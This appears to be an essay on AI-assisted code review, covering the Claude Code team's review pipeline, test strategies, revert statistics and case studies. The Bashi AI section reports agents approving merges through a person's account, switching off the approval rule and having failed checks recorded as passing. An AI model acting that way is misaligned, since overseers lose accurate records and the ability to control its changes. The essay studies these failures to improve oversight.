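The team regards human reading as an "imprecise proxy" for how risky a change is, and prefers to match each likely fault with the person or program best placed to catch it. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, want most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. (Osmani is the programmer who wrote about comprehension debt earlier in the year.) They count the time people spend repairing bad code as well as the time they spend reviewing it. A change goes through these stages:

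| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests and other automatic checks, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation |
| Required checks | The tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge |
| AI code review | Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real |
| Security review | A separate review looks for security problems; open findings from either review block the merge |
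| Risk-based approval | A classifier decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve, though some parts of the code always need a person |
| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest version of the shared code with the change added |
| Gradual release | Anthropic's employees use the change first, then users of the newest version, then everyone else |
| Recovery | The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble, switch features off or revert changes |

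*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's commentary on the post, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the checks among the parts that always need a person. The shop's payment code would therefore reach a person under this system. Before that, one of the reviewing agents might notice that the reference numbers expire too early. If every reviewer missed the fault, releasing the change to employees first would expose it only if the card company had a long outage during that stage.

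In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said in July that a code owner, the person responsible for a particular part of the product, still manually reviews every critical change to its core. Increasingly, Claude alone reviews changes to the outer layers. The team started with human review of everything and took more than six months to reduce it, dropping human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there". After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases for the AI reviewer.

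This is a careful way to build trust, but the 100% can only cover issues that somebody found. A fault that people and Claude both missed, and that never caused an incident, would not count against the reviewer.

Under this arrangement, code owners have to understand their own part of the product in detail. For the rest, the team depends on the classifier to identify risky changes. Somebody also needs to understand the classifier well, because no person sees the risky changes it misses. A fixed list of sensitive files is a useful second safeguard, though a change to a file that isn't on the list can still affect what customers pay.

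### Tests that replace some of the reading

Because people read so little of the code, the team depends heavily on its tests. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, warns that unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, can all pass while the feature as a whole is broken. He favours three other kinds. An end-to-end test runs the real program the way a user would, such as from adding an item to a cart to reaching the confirmation page. For a property test, someone states a condition that must always hold, and a library generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. A differential test runs an old and a new version of a program on the same inputs and compares the results.

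One property Osmani recommends testing is that doing something twice, such as retrying, has the same effect as doing it once. For the payment code, this would mean that each order leads to at most one charge, regardless of the number of retries or the time between them. If the test simulated lost replies and an eleven-minute wait, it would expose the double charge without anyone having to explain the sixty lines, but someone would have to know that this condition matters.

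Tests have replaced reading most completely where an older program already defined the correct behavior. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language. The change added more than a million lines. The main rewrite took 11 days, whereas one person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 83 working weeks to read a million lines. According to Willison, Sumner relied on agents that reviewed the code critically and on an existing test suite with a million assertions. The suite could check the new version because it did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the switch.

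Nobody could have applied the rule to that change, and discarding the change for that reason would have lost a working program. The approach suits rewrites and migrations much better than new features. The payment shop has no older version of the retry code to compare with the new one, so a person still has to specify the correct behavior.

### What a fall in reverts can prove

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's repository more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This counts against the simplest prediction, that a team that reads less of its code will soon revert more of it. But the total number of reverts could still have risen. For example, a revert rate of 5% would mean 50 reverts in 1,000 pull requests, and a rate 40% lower would mean 60 reverts in 2,000.

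Other things could also have lowered the share. Anthropic released several new models in those months, so the agents may have written better code. If the agents split the same work into twice as many pull requests, and each fault still led to one revert, the share would halve with no improvement in the software. Engineers can also deal with some faults by switching a feature off or adding a fix instead of reverting the code. The figure doesn't count silent defects either.

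Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it benefits if other teams decide they can leave most of the reading to machines. By November it was offering customers Claude Ship, a set of three agents that review pull requests, do the follow-up work on them and approve them. The follow-up and approval agents are still in beta (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). A more convincing test would randomly assign similar changes to AI review alone or to AI and human review, and then have independent engineers search both groups for faults.

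### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Several layers of checks help most when they miss different faults. Suppose five layers each catch half of the faults that reach them. If their misses are unrelated, about 3% of faults get past all five. But if one fault in ten is one that no layer can catch, perhaps because nobody stated the requirement, about 13% get through.

paddo's main objection to the Claude Code team's process is that every AI reviewer in it is Claude, so the reviewers may share blind spots with each other and with the agent that wrote the code. paddo has models from other companies look at changes too, and found 51 cases in which one of them had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of these reviews the other model reported at least one fault that Claude then accepted as real, and in 29 it reported a serious one. One of the serious faults was a refund counted twice after a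 payment service timed out, which is close to the fault in the payment code.

These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. A single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found serious faults, and some of the code changed between the two reviews. Claude also didn't review the same change again for comparison, and it might have found many of the same faults if it had. paddo has some evidence against this. In one benchmark task, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Using a second model also creates extra work, because about a quarter of its findings were wrong.

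A pull request from the Claude Code team went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This is a little like discarding code one can't explain, since it prompts the author to reconsider the approach, but it doesn't depend on the author admitting confusion.

### Who owns a change and who understands it

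Osmani, Lunt and Wang write that code review has two purposes, finding faults and building shared understanding of the code across the team. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani had already noted that teams used to learn how their system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. Armin Ronacher, a programmer quoted by Willison, similarly argues that anyone who wanted to change a colleague's code once had to read it and ask questions. Much of that was wasted time, he says, but some of it was how the two of them found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

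If agents do most of the reading, a team has to maintain its understanding of the code another way. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that engineers who submit complex pull requests might prepare a separate explanation for reviewers. Even so, the team accepts that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That was surely true of most large programs before coding agents, and Naur required only that the team collectively hold the theory of its program. It would be more worrying if nobody understood some part of the program at all, which is most likely to happen in the outer layers that only Claude reviews.

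One heading in the team's post is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for it. This is easy to apply when one engineer writes and merges a change. At Anthropic, though, an agent called Claude Tag, which works in the company's chat channels, lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests, according to Wu. Several people may have guided one of its sessions, and it can also propose fixes for new bug reports without being asked each time. A team that works like this has to name an owner for each change, because the agent can't be one. The owner must deal with any fault in the change, but may still have known too little to prevent it.

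### Approvals from an agent in a person's name

Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, found that an approval can reveal little about who made the decision. It was preparing for an audit of how it protects its clients' documents, and its evidence was a rule that someone other than the author had to approve every change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions.

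From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine bot updates, had a valid approval and had passed the required check. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes Manji had left the decision to it, but Manji kept no record of which.

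An auditor checking whether the approver could explain the code would first have to establish that a human had approved it. The engineers' approvals are not much clearer, because one of the two also relied on reviewing agents, though that engineer checked the agents' findings before deciding. Both engineers said review was most useful when it tested a change against something outside the diff. This fits the billing task in Dissanayake's experiment, where people had to compare the code with the written requirements to find the fault.

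Agents had interfered with the safeguards too. In the days before 3 October, they turned off the approval rule during individual merges, and a script recorded failed checks as passing. Manji recommends recording who made each decision separately from which account carried it out, and keeping agents away from the controls that apply to them. Anthropic does some of this. According to paddo, the Claude Code team's process never counts an agent's approval as a person's, and Osmani notes that the command developers use to try Claude Ship won't commit changes to the files that set rules for agents. But a team can enforce the distinction between human and agent approvals only if its agents don't use people's accounts.

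Of all these cases, Bashi AI's has the most complete records. Manji checked 30 of the matches between agents' commands and GitHub's records by hand, and 29 were right. The transcripts reliably show which commands agents issued, but not what any person read or understood.

### An operator who could not have written the code

In the case study by Ferris and Bonilla, an operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for note-taking, scheduling and payroll at a healthcare practice. She could hardly have built it if she had discarded all the code she could not explain.

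She controlled what the agents could access and which changes became permanent. She approved the approach before an agent wrote any code. Afterwards the project's tests ran, a separate agent reviewed the change, and she tried it on a private copy of the platform. Nothing went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to live data. They could propose lessons for a rulebook that the main agent reread at the start of each session, but she decided which to keep. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any of them the others' answers.

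She needed to know what each check had observed, what its result could establish, and what could happen as a consequence, but she didn't need to understand every choice the agents made in the code. A person can answer those three questions in their own words, so she could have applied a version of the rule to her checks and trusted one only if she could say what would make it fail.

She did something close to this with her tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had the fault that a test was meant to catch recreated, then confirmed that the test failed. The payment developer could do the same by shortening the limit on stored reference numbers from ten minutes to almost nothing. If every test still passed, none of them covered a retry after a number had expired. The developer would then know where to look without having to understand the sixty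 lines first.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared her collection of checks with four published security lists and rules that nobody had consulted while building it. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items (82%), a respectable result for someone without training. However, the lists are public, so the models that helped her may have learned from them. A check can also address an item without working correctly.

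Several of her checks didn't work as she expected. She could judge whether a page behaved properly by trying it, but she couldn't see for herself whether a backup was usable. The backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running and nothing reported a failure. In the most serious incident, a monitor treated legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

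An experienced engineer might have prevented some of this by reading the monitors' code, but being able to explain the code might not have been enough. Someone can accurately explain how a monitor confirms that a backup job finished and never ask whether the files can be restored. A better check would regularly restore a backup and open it. To address the other failures, the operator could set up an alert for when an expected audit doesn't run, and require a person's approval before a monitor repairs anything.

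The case shows that a person can direct the building of a working system without being able to explain its code, but not that the system is safe. Ferris and Bonilla didn't assess whether the platform was secure or met health-privacy law, and they had no similar platform to compare it with. The operator had set up both the platform and its safeguards, which may have made her account too favourable, so they checked it against six months of project records where they could. They could also describe only the failures that somebody eventually noticed.
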